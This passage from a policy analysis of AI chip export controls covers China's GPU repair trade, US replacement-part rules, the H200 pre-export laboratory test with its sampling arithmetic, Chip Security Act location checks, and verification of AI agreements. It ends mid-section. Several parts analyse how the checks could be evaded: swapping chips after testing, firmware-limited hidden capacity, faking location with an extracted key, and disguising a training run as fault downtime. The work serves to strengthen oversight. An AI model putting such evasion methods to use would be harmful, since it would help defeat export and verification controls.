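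Repair is cheap compared with buying another banned chip. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 and $20,000 to $30,000 for an A100. Even at the highest repair fee and the lowest H100 price, trying a repair first would save money on average if more than one in 16 repairs succeeded, assuming the owner also pays for failed repairs.

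The companies in the Reuters report test software, repair fans, diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. Industry sources told Reuters that some of the GPUs had run around the clock for years, and that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. The report does not break the failures down by type.

Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* suggests some likely faults, including dried-out thermal paste, damaged connector pins, failed power circuits and cracked solder joints. A repair shop can fix many of these, but not a cracked chip or a GPU that has separated from the layer connecting it to its memory. Tom's Hardware considers those failures relatively rare. These are informed guesses rather than findings from a count of actual repairs.

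The repair figures give a range for the number of banned chips in China that is far too wide for a regulator to rely on. At full capacity, the two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year. If each GPU needs a repair every two to five years, that is enough for 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs. But Delta's operators replaced only 0.4% to 0.8% of their GPUs a year, and at that rate 8,400 failures a year would mean one to two million GPUs. The lower estimate is more plausible, because many faults need a repair but not a replacement, and the GPUs in China have had years of hard use. Some of the A100s were also imported legally, since Nvidia had sold that model for more than two years before the ban.

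Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The repair trade is evidence against that claim, at least for the A100 and H100.

Owners now have even more reason to repair old chips. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported in October 2026 that A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. Newer chips cost far more. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* cites a Reuters figure from April 2026 of about $1 million for a server with eight B300s on China's grey market, or $125,000 per GPU. Neither article gives a newer count of repairs.

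### US export rules on replacement chips

US law allows some replacements for defective advanced chips without a new licence, even in China, under a licence exception called Servicing and Replacement of Parts and Equipment (RPL). *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, as published in July 2026 in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, includes RPL among the few exceptions open to chips classified as 3A090 and bound for China.

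The rule of 19 November 2026 probably did not change this. Holland & Knight list two licence exceptions that were removed along with the AI Diffusion Rule, and RPL is not one of them. RPL was already available for advanced chips before the AI Diffusion Rule, as a Federal Register notice (2024) shows.

The August 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* treats parts and whole products differently.

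| | Replacing a part | Replacing a whole product |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Lawfully exported, with no breach of its conditions | Exported under a licence or other US authorisation |
| Worn-out items | Allowed | Not allowed if worn out from normal use |
| Better performance than the original | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Stocks of spares | Only to refill an authorised stock | Not allowed |
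| Price, for China | No rule | Free, except for transport and labour |
| The old item | Destroyed abroad or returned | Destroyed abroad or returned |

A worn-out GPU may therefore qualify for replacement as part of a server but not as a standalone product. The regulation counts a circuit board with mounted components as a part, which seems to cover a single GPU module. It excludes major subsystems made up of several such assemblies, so a board carrying eight GPUs might not count as a part.

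A smuggled H100 meets neither set of conditions, because it was not exported lawfully. This is consistent with BNN Bloomberg's statement that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. An A100 sold there before the ban is a less clear case. It was exported lawfully, so the conditions for parts might cover it, but other export rules could still block a replacement.

The RPL exception is likely to matter most for H200s. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A chip exported under one of these licences could later qualify for replacement under RPL, which does not require a laboratory test. The replacement might therefore enter China untested, even though the original had to pass a test. The bureau can prevent this for parts by stating in the original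 licence that every replacement needs its own licence.

### Records a regulator would need

RPL requires exporters to ensure that the old item is destroyed or returned, but it does not specifically require them to keep proof of this for AI chips. For military items and equipment that detects explosives or concealed objects, exporters must keep a certificate of destruction or return, a description of the item, its location, and the name and address of whoever received it. The government could extend this requirement to AI chips.

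| Record | What it should show | What operators already keep |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Which board and which chip failed | The board's number, in diagnostic logs |
| Test result | What failed, and under which test | Diagnostic logs and memory-repair counts |
| Custody | Who held the unit, and when | Part of the history, in return requests and repair tickets |
| Destruction or return | That the chip cannot quietly go back into use | A receipt from the vendor, if they returned it |

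Operators already have much of the technical evidence. According to Nvidia's *Tesla Troubleshooting Guide*, an older manual, owners submit a Field Diagnostic log when they return a GPU, and the log's name includes the result and the serial number. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* states that memory repairs last for the GPU's whole life, so the GPU also carries part of its own history. Meta's cluster software, described in Facebook Research's *row_remap*, checks for failed repairs and can save the results.

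These records are least reliable for the most badly damaged chips. If Field Diagnostic crashes, the log gets a generic name with no result or serial number. A GPU that will not start cannot use its built-in key to prove its identity, so an inspector would have to trust the label on the board. The owner also runs the test and keeps the logs, though an inspector could repeat or watch the test if the chip still starts.

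Custody records matter because testing and repair are plausible reasons to move a chip across a border. The US nonprofit C4ADS traced shipments of Nvidia chips from Taiwan to Vietnam, some of which continued to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that Vietnam's testing facilities offer a good excuse for sending chips there. A regulator would need a dated record of each handover, signed by both parties, with a deadline for the chip to come back or reach the maker.

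To confirm that a chip was returned, the government could compare the owner's records with the maker's. Destruction is harder to prove. Cutting off the connectors or breaking the circuit board would not be enough, because a repair shop may be able to replace the pins or move the GPU to another board. An inspector should record the serial number and then watch the GPU chip itself being broken, which a repair shop cannot undo.

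## The US rule that H200-class chips be tested before export to China

Since 15 January 2026, exporters have had a realistic chance of getting a US licence to sell H200-class chips to China, provided an independent laboratory tests every shipment first. The laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared, but it does not have to show that they work well. The rule does not specify the test method or sample size.

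### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an export application case by case, instead of presuming refusal, only if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

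The law firm Covington (2026) counts nine certifications that an exporter must provide. The ninth covers the laboratory test, and most of the others concern supply and customers. The exporter must certify, for example, that sales to China will not delay US orders, that the chips are not for military use, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely. For each product, the computing power sold to China also can't exceed half of what US customers have received.

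The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It cannot have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, and it may not benefit from the export beyond its testing fee. Companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, cannot control it.

The laboratory must be able to confirm four values from the licence application:

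- TPP
- memory bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth, which is the total two-way speed of the chip's connections to the outside
- the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip

Each value must be "at or below" the declared figure. Only TPP and memory bandwidth also have a legal limit. The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the rule does not list it among the values to confirm.

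The regulation requires a review of every shipment. In the explanation published with it, the bureau adds that the laboratory may choose a representative sample instead of testing every chip. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to the bureau before the chips leave. The bureau can approve a licence before anyone has tested a chip if the exporter has promised to supply the certificate later.

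The exporter chooses the laboratory and pays it. The bureau describes third-party laboratories as unbiased because they have no ties to manufacturers or suppliers, but a laboratory that depends on one large exporter for its fees has a reason to please that exporter. The bureau's main protection against this is its power to revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, for any reason. All exporters using that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name a new one.

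The chips also have to be in the United States to qualify. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a chip made abroad would have to enter the country before it could go to China. Covington expects such chips to incur a separate 25% tariff on entry. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions* gives a price of about $27,000 for an H200. At that value, the tariff would be $6,750 per chip. President Trump had already announced that the government would take 25% of these sales, so bringing the chips in for testing also gives it a chance to collect that share.

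### Which chips are below the limits

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates the H200's TPP at 15,832, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, times 8. Half that speed on 16-bit numbers gives the same TPP.

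A US definition reprinted by the logistics company Gomsa (2026), apparently from the tariff notice, uses a chip's highest TPP if the value differs between bit lengths. It also uses the speed for dense matrices, in which the chip processes every number, rather than sparse ones, in which it can skip zeros. Nvidia advertises the H200 as twice as fast on sparse matrices, and counting that speed would give the chip a TPP of 31,664, well over the limit.

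The table uses National Law Review's TPP estimates. The H200's memory bandwidth comes from James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the TPP limit | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | Below 6,500 GB/s | Yes |
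| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 171% | Makes no difference | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 257% | Makes no difference | No |

The rule names the MI325X as an example of an eligible chip, so its memory bandwidth must be below the limit. The Blackwell B200 and B300 are too powerful to qualify, whatever their memory bandwidth.

An H200 could be almost a third faster and still be under the TPP limit, while the MI325X is only 81 points below it. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so a laboratory would have to check the memory to tell them apart.

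The limits apply to each chip, so they do not stop a buyer from making up the difference with more chips. Two to three H200s have the computing power of one B200. Only the licences and the 50% cap restrict the total. The cap also stops a maker from designing a slower Blackwell chip just for China, because it compares sales of the same product, and a product that no US customer has received would have a cap of zero.

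### Testing for a maximum

The test checks only that a chip's performance doesn't exceed a maximum, so a defective chip can pass. An H200 slowed by 28%, like the overheated GPU that Amazon's engineers found, would perform like a chip with a TPP of about 11,400, which is below its declared 15,832.

The rule's wording is not entirely consistent on whether a chip that runs slower than declared should pass. The laboratory checks that the chip's values are "at or below" the declared ones, but its certificate must confirm that the exporter's description is accurate. A strict laboratory might refuse to certify a chip that ran at half its declared speed, since the description would be wrong, while a less strict one could certify it because its speed was "at or below" the declared value. The certificate is therefore not reliable proof for a buyer that the chips work.

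Measured speed also understates TPP, which is based on a chip's theoretical peak, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. Suppose that chips reach 75% of their peak in the laboratory's test. A genuine H200 would then appear to have a TPP of 11,874. A chip that measured 15,832, the declared value, would pass a direct comparison even though its true TPP was about 21,100, which is over the legal limit.

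A laboratory could correct for this by testing a known H200 in the same way and comparing the results. This is practical because the rule requires the chip to be on sale already in the United States, so the laboratory could buy one from another supplier. But even a good comparison would not be precise enough for the MI325X, which is only 0.4% below the limit. In the tests by Golden and colleagues, repeated runs on a single GPU varied by more than that.

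The legal definition avoids this problem because it doesn't use measured speed. National Law Review describes TPP as derived from the manufacturer's performance claims, and the definition that Gomsa reprints also refers to those claims. A laboratory could therefore confirm that a chip is an H200 and calculate its TPP from the published peak. Speed tests would then mainly catch mislabeled chips, such as a B200 labeled as an H200.

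Interconnect bandwidth is harder to measure than the other values. The bureau's definition counts traffic in both directions over all the chip's connections, including the one to its server, but excludes links to other chips in the same package. The laboratory would have to load all these connections at once. The links between GPUs carry traffic only with another GPU at the other end, so the test needs a complete server or something close to it.

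### Hidden capacity

A chip's peak speed depends on how many arithmetic units are active, how much each one does per clock cycle, and how many cycles the chip runs per second. A maker can reduce the speed by permanently disabling some units, or by limiting the units or the clock with firmware, the chip's built-in software. Both methods could give the same speed test result, but someone may later be able to undo the firmware limit.

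For example, firmware that limited a B200 to 58% of its full speed would give it an apparent TPP of 20,880. The chip would pass a speed test against the legal limit, but anyone who removed the restriction would have a chip with a TPP of 36,000. A definition based on theoretical peak ought to count the hidden capacity, but a laboratory that takes the peak from the maker's claims will miss any capacity the maker has not mentioned.

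This is less of a concern for the H200 than for a chip designed to meet an export limit. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) points out that the H200 is the full version of Nvidia's Hopper design, whereas Nvidia cut down the H20 to comply with earlier US restrictions. The H200 therefore probably has little extra speed to unlock. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which gives the bureau a reason to ask about new firmware.

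To look for hidden capacity, a laboratory would need the maker's design documents, the ability to load other firmware, and perhaps a microscope to examine the chip. The rule requires the laboratory to have relevant expertise but does not require the maker to provide any of this access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says in its press release that the test verifies both "performance and security", but the regulation gives the laboratory no specific security task. It refers only to technical capabilities and functions, and the four values it lists all concern speed or memory. Checks for tampering, or for where a chip ends up, would need separate rules.

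### How many chips to test

The bureau allows sampling but does not specify a sample size. A laboratory could calculate one from the share of chips exceeding their declared values that it wants to be able to detect.

As with JEDEC's sample of 231 chips, the chance that all *n* chips in a random sample are acceptable is (1 − *q*)ⁿ if a share *q* of the shipment is wrong. For a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong chip, that probability must be no more than 5%, so the laboratory needs

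n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

If 1% of the chips are wrong, the answer is 299 chips. If 0.1% are wrong, it is 2,995.

The formula assumes that the shipment is much larger than the sample. In a smaller shipment, each acceptable chip the laboratory sets aside makes the next one slightly more likely to be wrong, so the laboratory can test fewer. The table shows how many chips it would have to test for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The last column uses a shipment of 10,000 because James reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about that many H200s in August.

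| Share of chips that are wrong | Very large shipment | Shipment of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 294 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| One chip in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9,500 |

Small shipments need proportionally more testing. If 1% of the chips in a shipment of 500 are wrong, the laboratory would have to test 225 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. If an exporter sent 10,000 chips in 20 such shipments, the laboratory would test 4,500 of them, instead of 294 for a single shipment. If only the total mattered, the laboratory could reasonably plan its sampling across several shipments, but the rule requires a review of each one.

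The sample also has to be random, because an exporter who could influence which boards the laboratory tested could keep wrong chips out of a sample of any size. The sample also has to be larger if the wrong chips are grouped together. If chips arrive on boards of eight and 1% of them are wrong, testing 38 boards, or 304 chips, gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong chip when the wrong chips are scattered evenly. If they fill whole boards, the chance falls to 32%, because the sample is in effect only 38 units. The laboratory would then have to test 299 boards to have a 95% chance.

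The formula also assumes that the test never misses a wrong chip. If it catches only half of them, the laboratory needs to test 598 chips instead of 299 to detect a 1% share of wrong chips. If every chip in the shipment has the same hidden firmware mode, a test that can trigger the mode needs only one chip, but a test that cannot trigger it will miss it however many chips are sampled.

False positives could lead the laboratory to reject acceptable shipments. If the test wrongly fails 1% of acceptable chips, a sample of 299 from a shipment with nothing wrong will contain at least one failure 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, this would still happen about a quarter of the time. A rule that allowed no failures would therefore need to include a retest before the laboratory rejected a shipment.

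Testing a sample of about 300 chips is probably enough if the aim is to limit China's computing power. Someone who replaced 1% of a 10,000-chip shipment with B200s would add only 1.3% to the shipment's total TPP, and would have a 95% chance of being caught. Replacing ten chips would escape notice about three times in four, but would add about 0.1%. Sampling is much less useful for finding faulty chips. Meta estimates that one device in a thousand makes silent errors, and a buyer who wants to remove those devices has to test every chip.

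Testing every chip might not cost much more than testing a sample of 299. Nvidia's third level of diagnostics takes at most 35 minutes on a server with eight Hopper GPUs. At that speed, testing 299 chips would take about 22 hours of server time, and testing 10,000 would take about 730. A laboratory running 50 servers at once could test all 10,000 in about 15 hours, plus the time to unpack and connect them. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $270 million. The bureau did not publish an estimate of testing costs. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year and a minimal increase in paperwork for reporting the results.

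### What the rule leaves out

The rule does not specify a test protocol, including the calculations to run, the firmware, the power limit or the chip's operating temperature. All of these affect the chip's speed, so two qualified laboratories could get different results for the same chip. The bureau issued the rule without a public comment period, as export-control law permits, so laboratories and chipmakers had no formal opportunity to propose a method.

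The rule sets no procedure for a shipment that fails. The exporter cannot ship without a certificate, but the rule does not specify whether it may remove the failed chips and send the rest, request a second sample, or go to another laboratory. This gap could weaken the test a great deal. A shipment in which 1% of the chips are wrong has a 5% chance of passing a sample of 299, so an exporter that could keep requesting new samples would have a better than even chance of passing by the fourteenth. The rule does not require the laboratory to report failures to the bureau.

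The rule also does not require the certificate to list serial numbers, or anyone to seal the chips after the test. The exporter could swap chips between the laboratory and the port, and no one could detect the swap from the certificate alone. However, the bureau states that it will routinely check the exporter's certifications by any method it considers appropriate, which could include inspecting a shipment before it leaves.

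The laboratory's job ends before export, and the rule does not provide for any later test in China. The certificate therefore does not cover later firmware changes or faults that develop in use.

The rule of 19 November 2026 probably left the testing requirement unchanged. Neither Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) nor Holland & Knight includes the laboratory test in its list of the rule's main changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended part 748 of the export regulations, which contains the testing clause, but that part also covers special authorisations for trusted buyers. The November rule removed the authorisation for data centres, and that may be the only reason for the amendment.

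### Licences and shipments in 2026

At first, China was as much of an obstacle to H200 exports as the United States. According to Covington, the Chinese government reportedly told companies in January that it would not approve H200 imports except in special cases, such as for research institutions. PC Gamer says that by March, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal were reporting that China had approved imports. The US government was then considering a cap of 75,000 chips for each Chinese customer, and any AMD chips would count toward it.

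James reports that Chinese companies had US licences by May, but few chips followed. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Kessler also said that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The number of licensed buyers was growing at the time, according to Li (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

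The first large deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received their 10,000 chips each. According to James, each company is licensed for up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together had approval for more than 400,000. James's figure would allow the three companies at most 300,000, and the difference is unexplained. On the Reuters figure, the August deliveries were at most 5% of what the bureau had approved.

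Little is publicly known about the tests. Exporters have to give the bureau the laboratory's name and address, but the rule does not require anyone to publish them, and press coverage of the shipments does not appear to identify a laboratory. James writes that each chip is inspected, which would be stricter than the rule requires. This may be the laboratory's actual practice or a loose description of the rule. No sample sizes, failure rates or methods have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests have ever prevented a chip from being exported.

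Supporters of the rule mostly defend the sales rather than the test. Kessler argued in the bureau's press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Nvidia called the policy a "thoughtful balance". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that sales discourage Chinese competitors such as Huawei from working harder to catch up, according to Deccan Chronicle.

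Critics objected to the number of chips and to who would use them. Saif Khan, a former technology official in the Biden White House, estimated that the rule would allow about two million H200-class chips into China, as much computing power as a typical leading US AI company then owned. He also expected the government to have trouble enforcing the rules on remote users. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, called the policy a "Band-Aid" and thought the export caps would be hard to enforce.

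A laboratory test addresses neither objection, because every chip in an order could match its declared specifications exactly, whoever the buyer is. Cybernews describes a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department had approved to buy H200s. Reporters found its listed building empty, and corporate records linked its owners to an investment firm under US restrictions.

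*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns exporters of added compliance burdens and the risk of certifying so much. The risk is probably greatest for the promises about the buyer's remote customers, which the exporter has to take largely on trust. The exporter at least has a laboratory's certificate for the four performance values.

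## Checks after sale: location, tampering and inspection

The laboratory test in the H200 rule happens once, before export. It may cover few chips from now on, because Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s under licence, according to Eastland. Two groups of proposals call for repeated checks after sale. Checks under the Chip Security Act, a US bill, would look for exported chips that have reached China or another prohibited destination. Checks under proposals for verifying international agreements on AI would also cover what the chips have been computing.

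### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the bill's text as of June. It would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. The department could accept any of the following:

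- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US company, or another company the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- a location check in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore seem not to cover a chip already installed abroad until that chip moves or changes hands. Chips in the United States are exempt, as are gaming cards.

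The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March would also have required exporters to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The June text only allows the department to include this requirement.

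The department would have to report on stronger mechanisms two years after enactment and annually for three more years. It would have to estimate what each mechanism would cost, whether it would slow the chip or create new security weaknesses, and how much someone would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. The department could then require the stronger mechanisms.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to put it and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but Eastland notes that it has passed one every year for half a century.

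### How signal delay shows where a chip is

In a location check, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures the round-trip time *t*. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

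where *c* is the speed of light. Each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 150 km.

For example, light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal from a landmark in Singapore would need at least 3 milliseconds to reach a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, and return. Even at the full vacuum speed, a 3-millisecond reply means the chip is within 450 km of Singapore. That rules out China, but the chip could be in Indonesia rather than Malaysia. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart but too coarse to identify a building.

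A busy server or a failing network adapter can delay the chip's reply and make the chip seem farther away. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the calculated maximum distance, so an honest owner can fail the check. The landmark can reduce these false alarms by sending several signals and using only the fastest reply.

A delayed reply cannot make a distant chip seem near, but anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore calls protection of the key the main security issue. The A100 has no such key, so its owners would need one of the bill's other options, such as inspection.

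Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the method, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. For a million chips, that is less than a dollar each. Investigating the chips that failed the check would probably cost much more.

### Arguments over the bill

Supporters point to smuggling cases. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that China was trying to get around US export controls, and cited the case of three people charged in March with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Supporters also argue that tracking could help honest buyers. The bill's original text suggests that better detection would allow more flexible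 export controls and larger shipments to partner countries (U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, disputes this. He says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, although they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

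Nvidia's own software is better evidence. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence to verify the location and identity of their GPUs (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool judges location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

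Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, so the industry would struggle to argue that remote monitoring is infeasible. But those GPUs are only about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia originally offered the software as an optional way to monitor hardware health, and customers who chose to install it had little reason to hide their chips. Its use so far is therefore weak evidence of how well the location check would work against a smuggler. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement.

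Another objection is that a tracking mechanism could create security weaknesses, or let the US government switch off other countries' chips. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement, because it would give chip-producing states too much control over them. The June text tries to address this concern by stating that nothing in the bill directs the department to require a kill switch, a limit on where a chip will work, or anything else that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, because the department keeps whatever powers it has under other export laws.

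Honest companies also have to spend time on compliance. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a reseller of Nvidia hardware with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that new US export rules had already added compliance work for properly screened customers. He would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval, which supports the argument that buyers will accept tracking in return for easier access to chips. The department could waive the mechanisms if they became an undue burden on US competitiveness, but only under further conditions and after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

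Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that the bill is too weak because an owner might be able to predict its "periodic" inspections. Rehman wants random or short-notice visits as well. This is a good point, since an owner who knew the date could bring diverted chips back for the day. The department could write surprise visits into its rules, but the June text doesn't require it to.

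Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The later text allows a year for the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the 2025 version, and stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment. These are upper limits, so the department could act sooner.

### Chips that stop answering

A chip cannot respond to a location check if it has failed, is in storage or is waiting for repair. On the Delta supercomputer, servers with H100s were available 99.3% of the time. At that rate, about 700 of 100,000 tracked chips would be unresponsive at any moment, even if nobody had smuggled any.

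The June text partly allows for this. The department's rule would have to account for the "reasonable time" owners need to check or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure. That time is difficult to set. One of Delta's H100 servers was out of use for 19 hours, so a one-hour limit would have produced a false alarm. A chip returned to its maker could be away for weeks, but a smuggler could move one across a border in days.

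Health data could help a regulator decide which of the chips that have stopped reporting to investigate first. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence uses the DCGM diagnostics and checks both the health and the integrity of GPUs. If a GPU had reported failed memory repairs before it went silent, a breakdown would be a plausible explanation. If it had seemed healthy, there would be more reason to visit the site. Healthy readings would not prove diversion, though, because GPUs can also fail without warning. Almost all of the GSP errors on Delta's A100s came without an earlier error.

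Repairs can also cause false tampering alarms. For example, older drivers report the Hopper memory repair as a mismatch. The regulator would need an up-to-date list of approved repairs and the measurements they produce.

The bill deals with repair most directly in the option that relies on a company's statements. A US company using this option must keep secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of its chips, and must carry out or directly supervise the repairs. The bill sets no similar conditions for owners who use location checks.

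### What an international agreement would have to check

The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips in the United States, but countries that agreed to limit AI development would want to check one another. Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China could do this, assuming that either might use state resources to cheat. Inspectors would first have to locate the chips, then establish that nobody was using them for a prohibited training run.

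Ansari's survey rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows the ratings for those most relevant to checking installed chips.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Register of chips, from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Location check by signal delay, in software | Near-term |
| Location check built into hardware, with strong protection against tampering | Needs research and development |
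| Proof of training, including recomputation | Needs research and development |
| Sealed processor that monitors the chip | Needs research and development |

"Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that need research and development are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that assume these mechanisms already exist. The June text of the Chip Security Act mostly follows that advice, because its first requirements cover only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

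Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This is the simplest method, and inspectors could start immediately. If a country had declared 100,000 chips in servers of eight, and an inspector needed five minutes per server, a full count would take about 1,040 hours, or half a year's work for one person. Checking a random sample would be much faster, but neither method would find chips the country had never declared. Scher and Thiergart therefore want to follow chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

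Counting chips does not show how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre declares how it has used its chips, inspectors verify as much of this as they can, and the unverified hours must be too few for a violation. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H200s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors cannot verify 5% of these hours and the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the unverified hours are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. At this rate, they would be enough for 10²⁵ operations after about 20 months. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have "high impact capabilities".

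Hardware faults make it harder to account for all the hours. Meta's training job on 32,000 GPUs lost 3% to 5% of its time, and Reflection's run lost about 27% before the company improved its methods. If the data centre in the example could not account for 27% of its hours, the missing hours would be enough for 10²⁵ operations in less than four months. An operator could hide a run by reporting its hours as time lost to faults. Inspectors would therefore need records of failures and restarts, and some way to confirm them.

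### Sampling chips for evidence of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips have been doing without watching all of them. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those parameters. Governments would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. The scheme would not apply to consumer devices.

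In the inspection Ansari describes, the firmware computes a short code from each snapshot and stores it or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors then examine the logs of a sample of chips. If they find a snapshot that does not belong to any declared run, the developer has to explain it.

The sample can be small because a large training run needs many chips for a long time. Suppose that a country has 100,000 chips, that 5,000 of them work on a prohibited run for three months, and that inspectors examine 20 random chips a month. By the end of the run they will have examined 60. The chance that at least one was part of the run is

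1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ = 95%

Using fewer chips for longer would not help the developer much. With 500 chips, the same run would take 30 months, and inspectors would examine 600 chips in that time. The chance that at least one of them came from the run would again be 95%, although inspectors would probably find it later. If only half of the chips in the run had kept a usable snapshot, inspectors would need to examine about 40 chips a month for the same result.

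These figures assume that inspectors choose the chips, that the register is complete, and that the sampled chips still work. If an operator could replace a selected chip by reporting it as broken, the sample would no longer be random. Inspectors would have to examine the broken chip's stored logs, or treat a high failure rate among selected chips as a warning sign.

### When honest recomputation disagrees

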